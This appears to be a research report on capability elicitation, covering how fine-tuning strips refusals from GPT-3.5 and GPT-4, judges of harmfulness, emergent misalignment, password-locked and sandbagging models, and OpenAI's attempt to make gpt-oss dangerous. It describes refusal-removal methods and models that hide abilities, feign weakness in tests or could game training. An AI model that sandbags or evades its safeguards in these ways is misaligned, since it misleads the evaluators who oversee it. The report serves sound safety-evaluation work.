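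The target answers in the training file came from a version of Llama 2 70B without safety training, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The tuned GPT-4 still scored well above GPT-3.5 on all four tests. Its scores should have dropped a good deal if it had learned to match the quality of those answers as well as their compliance. This is decent evidence that an evaluator can use a weak model's answers to remove a strong model's refusals while keeping most of the strong model's general ability.

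Zhan and colleagues also used a fifth benchmark, TruthfulQA, but scored only whether the answers were informative, not whether they were true. GPT-4's score rose from 0.985 to 0.996 and GPT-3.5's from 0.956 to 0.998. A model that declines less often should score higher on that measure, so it is better treated as a measure of willingness to answer than of ability.

The mathematics scores are suspiciously low. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.1 per cent on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B, a later but very small model. GPT-4's 37 per cent probably reflects the test setup more than its ability. The comparison before and after tuning is still fair if the setup was the same both times, but neither score is a good estimate of GPT-4's ability in mathematics.

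None of these benchmarks covers the subjects of a dangerous-capability test, and the tuned GPT-4 still tended to refuse requests on weapons topics outside its training data. The study therefore reports a high compliance rate on requests like the training data and good accuracy on harmless questions, but no accuracy figure for weapons questions. Multiplying the 94.9 per cent compliance rate by the MMLU score, which gives 77 per cent, would be meaningless because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

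### What harmfulness judges reward

Open-ended harmful requests rarely have an answer key, so most studies of refusal removal ask a judge to rate the answers. Nikolić and colleagues point out that deciding whether a bomb design is good takes expertise, which human raters often lack. Replacing them with a language model raises the same problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's own performance on a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task, and that such judges' verdicts often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. A judge that can't tell a working procedure from a broken one has to rely mostly on surface features, such as whether the answer complies, stays on the subject and is detailed.

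Souly and colleagues compared automated judges' scores with human ratings. They used 17 jailbreak methods to collect 1,361 answers from four models to 60 harmful requests. Five people rated the answers, and the researchers took the median rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge scored answers 0.208 higher on average than the people did. A search for refusal phrases scored them 0.484 higher, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.161 lower.

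Their own judge, StrongREJECT, was only 0.012 too high. It combines three ratings:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 1 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.75. An answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

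The gap of 0.208 can't be used to correct the harmfulness rates of Qi and colleagues, because it is an average over all scores, whereas their rates count only answers with the top score. The answers in the comparison also came from models given unusual prompts, which may produce more rambling and empty text than fine-tuning does.

StrongREJECT improves on the older judges but still doesn't establish that an answer is correct. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, and they hired general labellers. Close agreement with those labellers shows that the judge can identify answers a lay reader would find useful, but not that it could grade an advanced laboratory protocol. StrongREJECT's formula has no term for agreement with a reference answer, so a detailed, confident and wrong protocol could score close to 1.

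Some judges also misjudge the opposite case, an answer with no content at all. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on replies that agree to help and promise a guide but then stop. One widely used judge gave these replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it is explicitly instructed to treat them as harmless. The same family of judges was good at recognising refusals, so its scores are a better guide to whether a model will help than to how competent that help is.

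*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern when two language models rated the same 140 answers. They agreed in 94.9 per cent of cases on whether the tested model had complied, but gave the same harm score in only 63.0 per cent. Nearly all the differences in harm score were a single point, which still matters for a rate that counts only the top score. Even when two judges agree, both can be wrong.

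Suppose another tuned copy answers all 200 questions in the invented test and gets 80 right. A judge that rewards compliance would rate this second copy above the first, which answered 180. But the first copy scores higher against the answer key, with 54 per cent to the second's 40.

### How much accuracy a model loses

Getting past a model's refusals can make its answers worse. To measure the loss, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a version of the model that never refused them. Researchers usually have neither for harmful requests. Nikolić and colleagues got both by making models refuse harmless subjects. They measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 biosecurity questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems, then instructed or trained the models to refuse one subject or the other. After that, they tried eight ways of getting the answers back, including fine-tuning.

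They call the loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

loss = (original accuracy − accuracy among the answers afterwards) / original accuracy

The definition leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so those refusals don't count towards the loss. In the invented test, 60 per cent of the tuned copy's answers were right. If an unrestricted version of the same model would have scored 75 per cent, the loss would be (75 − 60)/75, or 20 per cent.

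The worst prompting method cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent, even though the model was answering again, whereas fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy on both sets of questions. How often a method got an answer was a poor guide to how good the answers were. On the biosecurity questions, fine-tuning got past refusals about as often as one of the prompting methods that reduced accuracy most.

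This is the best direct evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals without much loss of ability, but the conditions were favourable. The refusals covered a single subject, and the researchers had only just added them. To remove them, the team trained the model on proper questions and answers from the same subject, which could also have refreshed its knowledge. A commercial model has had far more safety training, and tuning it on a few compliant answers to unrelated requests does not refresh its knowledge of the subject being tested.

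Newer models seem to lose less under prompting too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports average relative losses of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues had not found that more capable Llama models lost less. If the newer trend holds, evaluators have less reason to prefer fine-tuning for accuracy, and developers have less reason to hope that an attacker will end up with a less capable model.

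An outsider using a hosted fine-tuning service can't calculate how much accuracy the model loses on hazardous questions, because the formula requires an unrestricted version of the model. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions. The nearest substitute is to test the model on questions in the same subject that look harmless enough for the public model to answer, like the chemistry questions that Bowen and colleagues used. If accuracy on those drops from 72 to 60 per cent after tuning, the tuned model's answers to the more dangerous questions probably understate what the original knows.

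### Could the training have taught the ability?

A sceptic might object that fine-tuning put the ability into the model and the evaluator then mistook it for something the model had all along. Ten short examples can't contain the facts behind a hundred correct answers on other questions, but they can set a manner of answering: comply, give the details, leave out the warning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain with information theory why choosing a manner takes so much less data than teaching a subject. Their measure starts from the penalty in the training formula, counted in bits by taking logarithms to base 2. Let ℓᵢ be the penalty on example i just before the model trains on it, and let L be the finished model's average penalty on new examples. The excess description length of n examples is

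EDL = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (ℓᵢ − L)

The total estimates how much the model has learned from the training file that also helps with new examples. It is calculated by subtracting the finished model's average penalty from the penalty on each example and adding up the results. If the penalties on five examples are 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits and the finished model's average is 1, the total is 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits, 5 of them from the first example. If the target answers are random, the model may memorise them but can't predict new ones any better, so the total stays around zero however long the training lasts.

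Donoway and colleagues use simple cases to show the difference between selecting an ability and teaching one. A person who asks a model for 2 + 2 might want the number, a description of the problem or another sum with the same result. One example shows the model which is wanted, without teaching it arithmetic. If a learner starts with eight equally likely rules and an example fits only one, that example supplies 3 bits of information about the rule. Unrelated facts take more examples to teach, because knowing one doesn't help with the next. If a task needs 100 such facts and each example shows one at random, seeing them all takes 519 examples on average.

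These cases are idealised, as Donoway and colleagues say. Two abstracts report similar results for actual language models. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance if the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

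Donoway and colleagues note that accuracy can start equally low and rise with more data whether the ability was hidden or absent before fine-tuning. A sharp rise after a few examples and little afterwards suggests that the ability was already there, while a long climb as the examples cover more of the subject suggests that fine-tuning taught it. But models learn the layout of an answer before its substance, so a sharp rise may only show that the model has learned the layout. An evaluator should therefore score only the part of the reply that contains the answer.

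In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task for a given model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model's weights. The program can include training data, changes to the weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any working program gives an upper limit. They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, so most of what those tasks require must already be in the weights.

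They also found that getting the best performance could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes for models that had only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude. So a model can hold most of what a task needs in its weights and still require a great deal of data to perform it well. A small hosted fine-tuning job could miss such an ability.

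The argument from file size is weaker for larger files. Zhan and colleagues' 340 examples came to 87,743 tokens, or roughly 350 kilobytes of text if a token averages four characters. That is more than twice the size of the 151-kilobyte programs and enough to hold many facts. For a file like this, the source of its contents provides a better argument. A weaker model wrote the target answers, so if the tuned GPT-4 gets something right that the weaker model couldn't, the knowledge didn't come from the file.

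Commercial fine-tuning was also a poor way to teach facts, at least in 2024. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used hosted services to tune three OpenAI models and two Google ones on recent news, invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and computer code. After 30 passes through new facts, the OpenAI models repeated the training answers almost perfectly. But across all five models, accuracy on altered questions averaged 37 per cent for new facts and 19 per cent for updates to old ones. On questions about whether an invented person weighed more than a certain amount, the largest improvement was from 38 to 45 per cent, and no model got better at comparing two people.

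The averages understate how well OpenAI's service worked because they include the Google models, which learned almost nothing. Some OpenAI models did well when the test only reworded a news question from the training file, so a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model knew the fact before fine-tuning. Correct answers that combine several facts absent from the file are much harder to attribute to fine-tuning.

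Some evaluators fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists this as one of two common approaches, along with prompting a helpful-only model. Training on examples of good performance may well teach the model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already had. This may hardly matter for estimating the risk if an attacker could get the same data, since the attacker would end up with the same model. But if specialists had to write the data, the result is better evidence of what a model can do with their help than of what the public model knows.

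### When narrow data changes a model broadly

Training on a small or narrow dataset can also produce behaviour that its subject wouldn't suggest. In 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on insecure code, and the tuned model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that had security flaws.

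*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also describes a control that Betley and colleagues ran. They kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was as insecure as before, so its flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. The effect seems to depend on what the exchange implies about the assistant, since a teacher who shows flawed code to a class is helping, whereas an assistant that slips it into someone's program is not.

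Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set three times and tested it with 44 questions meant to bring out malicious or unethical replies. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, the subtle kind slightly more so, but correct answers did not. One copy fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

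They then repeated the experiment on a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, it already scored 7 per cent for misalignment, but its bad replies were confined to a few narrow areas. Training on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. The helpful-only version had never been trained to refuse, so the effect can't be just the loss of safety training. The misalignment is also easy to undo. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

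Several studies trace the behaviour to personas, or characters, the model learned from pretraining text. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. When the researchers blocked a set of persona-related directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the same directions to an untuned model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

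The origin of these characters doesn't fully explain what triggers them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) matched the relevant patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did, so the form of the training data matters as well as its subject. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues propose another reason for the broad effect, which is that training finds a general change in character more easily than a change limited to one subject.

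These experiments mainly measure what a model tends to do. Recommending a bank robbery doesn't show that a model could plan one. The tuned copy also doesn't show how the public model "really" behaves. Both copies started from the same weights, but the wrong-advice data brought out a different character, while the correct-advice data left the usual one in place.

The effect could still distort a test of ability. A file meant to remove refusals may contain poor or false answers, particularly if a weaker model wrote them and nobody checked. Training on it might make the model adopt a character that gives bad answers on purpose or doesn't care whether they are right. A low score would then reflect the training file more than the model's knowledge. Zhan and colleagues' benchmarks suggest that this didn't happen to GPT-4 on a large scale, but those benchmarks covered only harmless subjects.

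### Controls that help

No single test can separate willingness, competence, teaching and damage, but a few inexpensive controls rule out some of the explanations.

| Control | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark answers against a reference key and report refusals separately | Whether a higher score comes from more answers or better ones | Reference answers are easier to write for short questions than for long procedures |
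| Test topics that the training file leaves out | That correct answers did not come from the file | The model may still refuse on those topics |
| Tune a weaker model on the same file | Whether the file alone is enough to produce the answers | Models differ in how well they learn from examples |
| Test harmless questions in the same subject before and after | Whether the tuning cost accuracy | Harmless questions may be easier than dangerous ones |
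| Tune another copy on correct, harmless answers in the same format | Whether a change comes from the content or from any further training | Even harmless data can weaken refusals |

One control is to train a weaker model on the same file. Suppose both models then answer 90 per cent of the invented test, but the strong one is right in 60 per cent of its answers and the weak one in 27 per cent, close to what guessing would give. Training on the file evidently made both models comply, and the file is unlikely to have supplied the strong model's answers. Zhan and colleagues' benchmark results include a comparison of this kind, in which GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 on MMLU by 13.0 percentage points before tuning and 12.6 after. They report no such comparison for hazardous questions.

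A weaker model may be worse at learning facts from a file, which would make its low score less informative. This isn't always so, since GPT-4o mini picked up new facts better than the larger GPT-4o in Wu and colleagues' tests. An evaluator can check by adding a few invented facts to both training files and seeing which model learns them.

Leaving the tested topic out of the tuning data gives the best protection against teaching the model the answers, but it makes refusals more likely to survive, as Zhan and colleagues found with weapons. If the evaluator adds examples from the topic to remove those refusals, a sceptic can again object that the tuning taught the model the answers. A reasonable compromise is to add only examples that contain no technical knowledge beyond what the untuned model already gives freely, and to report how many questions the tuned model answered and how many of those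 answers were right. If a model answers 40 of 200 questions on an omitted topic and gets 30 right, that is strong evidence of knowledge, even though it refused the other 160.

These controls can show that the model had an ability before tuning, but not how much of that ability the tuning failed to bring out. To measure that shortfall, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models with deliberately hidden abilities.

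## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues had to build such models because they knew of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that ordinary prompting had missed. (In one, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.)

### Locking an ability behind a password

A password-locked model does a task well only when the prompt contains a particular string, the password. Making one takes a weak model, a strong model and a set of practice problems. Both models answer the problems, and the researchers fine-tune a third model, built on the same base as the strong one, on the combined set

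D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x, strong answer to x)}

where x stands for a problem. The third model learns to imitate the weak model by default and the strong model when it sees the password. Most of the prompts with weak answers (80 per cent) contained a wrong password, which taught the model to react to one string only and not to any odd piece of text.

Someone who doesn't know the password then tries to bring the ability back. The experimenter does know it, and can work out how much of the hidden ability the attempt recovered:

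share recovered = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

A password-locked model might score 10 per cent without the password and 50 per cent with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 40 per cent, it has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or three quarters. Outsiders cannot calculate this fraction for a commercial model because they have no equivalent of the score with the password.

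Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks and open-weight models with about 7 billion weights, which was small even in 2024.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining why a piece of code is wrong | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
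| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The answer key |

Locking, elicitation and the final test each used separate problems, so a model could not score well by repeating answers it had seen.

### One demonstration or several hundred

A demonstration is a problem paired with a good answer. On the three tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, but it can switch the locked model from one way of answering to another that it already had.

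Recovering the model's performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a short one and is harder to memorise. An MMLU answer is one of four options, so it carries at most 2 bits, and a model can fit a handful of such answers without changing how it answers the next question.

This matters because much of the testing for dangerous knowledge uses multiple-choice questions. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry set that Bowen and colleagues used, has about 400 questions. An evaluator who needed a few hundred for training would not have many left for the test.

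The MMLU result also complicates Donoway and colleagues' rule of thumb that a score needing many training examples to rise suggests fine-tuning is teaching the model a new ability. The MMLU score took hundreds of examples to rise even though the model had the ability from the start. The rule seems more reliable for long answers than for multiple choice.

### Poor demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist for the task an evaluator cares about most. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets the problems wrong. The tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and more demonstrations didn't eliminate the difference.

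The researchers think this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for abilities related to weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the older model did those tasks badly, training on its answers could have limited the newer model's performance.

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on weak answers, and its benchmark scores hardly fell. This may be because the answers showed compliance with harmful requests and included no bad solutions to school mathematics problems. Greenblatt and colleagues' training file, by contrast, contained bad attempts at the tested task itself. Weak answers are therefore likely to lower a model's score on the subject they cover.

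There was another weakness in the task of explaining faults in code. Training the locked model on good reference explanations never raised its score to the level it reached with the password. The strong model behind that higher score had been trained partly with reinforcement learning, which gave better results than imitating the reference explanations, and the locked model probably couldn't imitate them well either. When the team trained the locked model on the strong model's answers instead, it came very close to its full score. The ability could be recovered this way, but no real evaluator could use the method, because it requires demonstrations from the model whose ability is in question.

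### From one subject to another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for one part of a field but none for the part that matters. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject or difficulty level and measuring their performance on the others. Within mathematics, this restored the ability as fully as training on the whole range did. In a model with both code and mathematics locked, training on either one also unlocked the other. Results on MMLU depended on which group of subjects supplied the training questions.

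More surprisingly, unlocking still spread between subjects when each had its own password, even with few demonstrations. However, these locks worked less well. Models scored higher without the password and lower with it, particularly when the subjects were hard to tell apart, so poor locks may explain some of the easy transfer.

The results are encouraging for testers because they suggest that fine-tuning on good answers to harmless problems could bring out a model's hidden ability on dangerous ones. But the results depend on how the model hides the ability, and a later experiment included a model that hid it more narrowly.

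### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several reinforcement learning methods for cases where nobody can write a good answer but somebody can recognise one. In these methods, the model attempts problems and the training favours the correct attempts. In each round of the simplest method, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems, and the researchers keep the best 64 answers and train the model on them. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts.

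This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining faults, but only if the locked model's default answers were good enough. A model that gets 5 per cent of problems right will produce about 32 correct answers in a round of 640, which is enough to learn from. At a success rate of one in 10,000, it would produce about three in all 50 rounds. In mathematics, the weak model, Pythia-1B, was so bad that the locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution, and training made much less progress.

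Ordinary fine-tuning on a few middling demonstrations, followed by training on rewards, often produced high scores in fewer steps than training on rewards alone.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning offers something similar for closed models. Customers don't have to write expert answers, but they must be able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and the starting model must already get some right.

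### A game between two teams

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were locked. A real evaluator would not know whether a model was locked, and might instead be testing an honest model that is weak or odd. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest designed to reproduce this uncertainty. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly in a test.

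One team prepared five models, and the other had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the size of the models in the earlier study. Both imitated a much smaller Llama model when locked. Cedar underperformed on many subjects, but Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The other three models were built on different base models and had no hidden abilities, but the first team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team.

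In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models as more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they would be confident in deploying. They had trouble partly because new prompts raised the honest models' scores about as much as the locked models' scores.

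In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train on up to 16 demonstrations per test from a stronger model. They chose to use just one, hoping it would bring out a sandbagging model's hidden abilities without teaching an honest model much. They classified two of the five models correctly, Cedar and one of the honest models, which is slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

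That score understates how well the method works. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of the tested task raised its score above what it achieved with the password every time. The investigators had no time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles. They had also become less suspicious of it, because training on two other tests had not raised its hacking score. When the researchers trained Oak on the puzzles after the game, its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

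| Training | Cedar (locked on many subjects) | Oak (locked on hacking puzzles only) |
|---|---|---|
| One correct demonstration of the tested task | Above its score with the password | Up about 35 points on the hacking puzzles |
| One correct demonstration of a different task | Usually a large gain; a science question added 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 at noughts and crosses | No gain on the hacking puzzles |
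| Helpful answers to harmful requests | No gain; most scores fell | No gain; most scores fell |

The second row qualifies the earlier finding that unlocking spreads from one task to others. Cedar, which had a single broad lock, scored 31 per cent on the hacking puzzles without its password and 58 per cent with it. One demonstration on an unrelated science question recovered 17 of those 27 hidden points, or 63 per cent. With Oak, a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised the score on those problems by 7 points but didn't change the hacking score. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of Oak's sandbagging. An evaluator who trains a closed model on harmless neighbouring tasks can't tell beforehand whether the model resembles Cedar or Oak.

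Oak's 35-point gain on the hacking puzzles also needs careful interpretation, because training did more than unlock the model. Oak scored 28 per cent without the password and 41 per cent with it, so the lock hid only 13 points. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 56 per cent before the locking, so some of the gain probably came from repairing damage that the locking had done. Adding 35 points to 28 gives 63 per cent, which is also higher than the original model's score.

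Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. Most models rose to nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had learned from the demonstration.

These gains made it hard to say which models had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know how capable a model can be, since they don't need to know whether the first score was low because of deceit or poor prompting. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, and they consider detecting it harder.

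### Training against refusals

The last row of the table is the most relevant to hosted fine-tuning. The investigators trained the models to give helpful answers to harmful requests, as the studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did to remove refusals. Refusal rates quickly dropped to near zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most fell as the training went on. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried other training settings and still found no significant gain.

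Cedar and Oak answered the test questions rather than refusing them, but gave wrong answers in the style of a smaller model. Training that makes a model more willing to answer therefore has little to correct in them.

Earlier work had been more favourable. According to Taylor and colleagues, training against refusals did bring out hidden performance from password-locked models in two previous studies, by Benton and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025). Hofstätter and colleagues also made some locks harder to get around by adding circuit breaking, a technique originally meant to stop models from producing harmful text. Fine-tuning still overcame these locks, but adjusting the models' internal activations did not.

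Taylor and colleagues explain the disagreement mainly by the training data. The earlier studies wanted to remove sandbagging rather than detect it, so they could use examples of compliance that were much closer to the test questions. Such examples are more likely to raise a sandbagging model's score, but they are also more likely to raise an honest model's score, which would have defeated the purpose of the game. If this is right, the studies don't contradict each other. Both kinds of data can be called "anti-refusal training", but helpful answers to dangerous chemistry questions demonstrate chemistry as well as removing refusals, while helpful answers about fraud only remove refusals. However, none of the results Taylor and colleagues describe compares the two kinds of data on the same locked model, and their models differed from the earlier ones in size and in how they were locked.

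Even unrelated training can sometimes break a lock. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, locked a newer open-weight model, Qwen-3.6-35B, so that it would miss certain kinds of security flaw in code. Without its password, the model found 0.7 per cent of the flaws in the test. After 64 steps of training on a weaker model's answers to everyday Alpaca instructions unrelated to security, it found 31.4 per cent.

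After 64 steps of training, the locked model scored 31.4 per cent, less than half the original, unlocked model's 71.2 per cent. The same training cut the unlocked model's score to 32.0 per cent, which suggests that the lock had practically gone and that damage from the training kept the score down. An evaluator with a closed model would see only the 31.4 per cent and could easily mistake it for the limit of the model's ability.

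Much less training on the task itself did better. Two training steps on the weaker model's mostly wrong attempts to find the flaws brought the locked model's score to 61.4 per cent. That fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that a model can outperform a poor teacher without reaching its own full ability. Oddly, the same two steps reduced the unlocked model's score to 23.5 per cent, so brief training of this kind can greatly raise or lower a score.

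Any provider will accept everyday instructions as fine-tuning data, and on this evidence they might be enough to expose some hidden abilities. However, the null results on Cedar and Oak show that they don't do so reliably.

### Two operations with different data

The early studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 removed refusals, which changes how often a model answers. The success with a single demonstration in the locked models came from task-specific elicitation. In this method, an evaluator trains a model on good solutions to the task under test, which changes how well it does the task. That success is therefore not evidence that ten compliant answers bring out everything a commercial model can do.

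Removing refusals may be enough for many commercial models. If safety training has only taught a model to decline questions about toxins, the tuned copy will answer them as well as it can. But an outsider can't check that this is all the training did. A developer might have tried to erase the knowledge and only suppressed it, or the model might do badly for reasons nobody intended. Taylor and colleagues also raise the possibility that training against refusals itself produces hidden underperformance, if it penalises open refusals but not poor answers. A tuned copy that answers 180 of 200 hazardous questions and does no better than guessing may therefore lack the knowledge, or may have knowledge that its answers don't show.

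Task-specific elicitation would help to separate those cases, but for a hazardous task it requires training data that a provider's screening is designed to reject. To find out whether a model can plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, an evaluator would have to upload correct plans for similar syntheses. Better demonstrations are also more dangerous, which gives the provider more reason to reject them. Refusal removal suffers less from this conflict because its examples don't need to contain any expertise, or even to be correct.

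The evaluator can instead fine-tune the model on good solutions to harmless tasks in the same field, such as ordinary synthesis problems from a chemistry course. If the ability comes back, as it did in Cedar, the result is useful evidence, but otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the model is like Oak. Writing the demonstrations is also a problem, whatever data the provider allows. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability is greater than that of the people demonstrating the task, which is also when missing the ability would be most serious.

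### How far locked models resemble real ones

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. The lock is a simple rule added by fine-tuning at the end of training, and fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models, of 18 million weights, that applied a series of made-up functions to lists of numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it afterwards, but the amounts were still small and every model could be unlocked.

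Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their strong models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. An ability that a commercial model learned incidentally during pretraining and has never needed to use could take many more examples to bring out. For that reason, they consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

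A model that is deliberately sandbagging and detects that it is being trained could perform well on the training examples to avoid further changes and then underperform elsewhere. It could also fail so consistently under reinforcement learning that no output earns a reward. The locked models in these studies follow a fixed rule and don't adapt. Finke and colleagues built a test model to resist elicitation, and it withstood both prompts and training for far longer than an ordinary password-locked model did.

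Nearly all the tasks had answers that could be marked right or wrong, unlike helping a person through weeks of laboratory work or deciding what to try next in a research project. Taylor and colleagues note that model solutions for such open-ended tasks may be impossible to produce, and that copying another model's solutions could disrupt the way a reasoning model works through a problem. The unlocked Qwen model's score fell from 71.2 to 32.0 per cent after it trained on a weaker model's answers and reasoning, which suggests that such disruption is a practical concern.

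The studies also involved few models and people. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators, so their results can't show how often an audit would succeed. In all three studies the researchers had the weights, whereas a customer of a hosted service would have to get the same effect with the few controls the provider offers.

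## What access to the weights adds

Anyone with a model's weights can train it on any data, by any method, for as long as they can pay for the computing. Experiments on open-weight models therefore help show how much an evaluator loses by using a hosted service.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. Because the company could not add safeguards or withdraw the model after release, it first tried to do what a capable attacker might do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the attempt. The imagined attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but had the skill to train it further and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

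The team used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and after slight changes to the settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stopped at about this point, but Wallace and colleagues went on to train one version for biology and another for hacking. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on public and in-house biology questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles, using a command line with security tools installed. It could also browse the web, but the team blocked the sites that contained solutions.

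The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the same work. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of the model, so their figures can differ a little.

| Test | Level for comparison | gpt-oss after domain training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
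| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (experts' most common answer) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | OpenAI's o3, a closed model | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated network attacks | All five (what the team expects of a professional) | None without hints |

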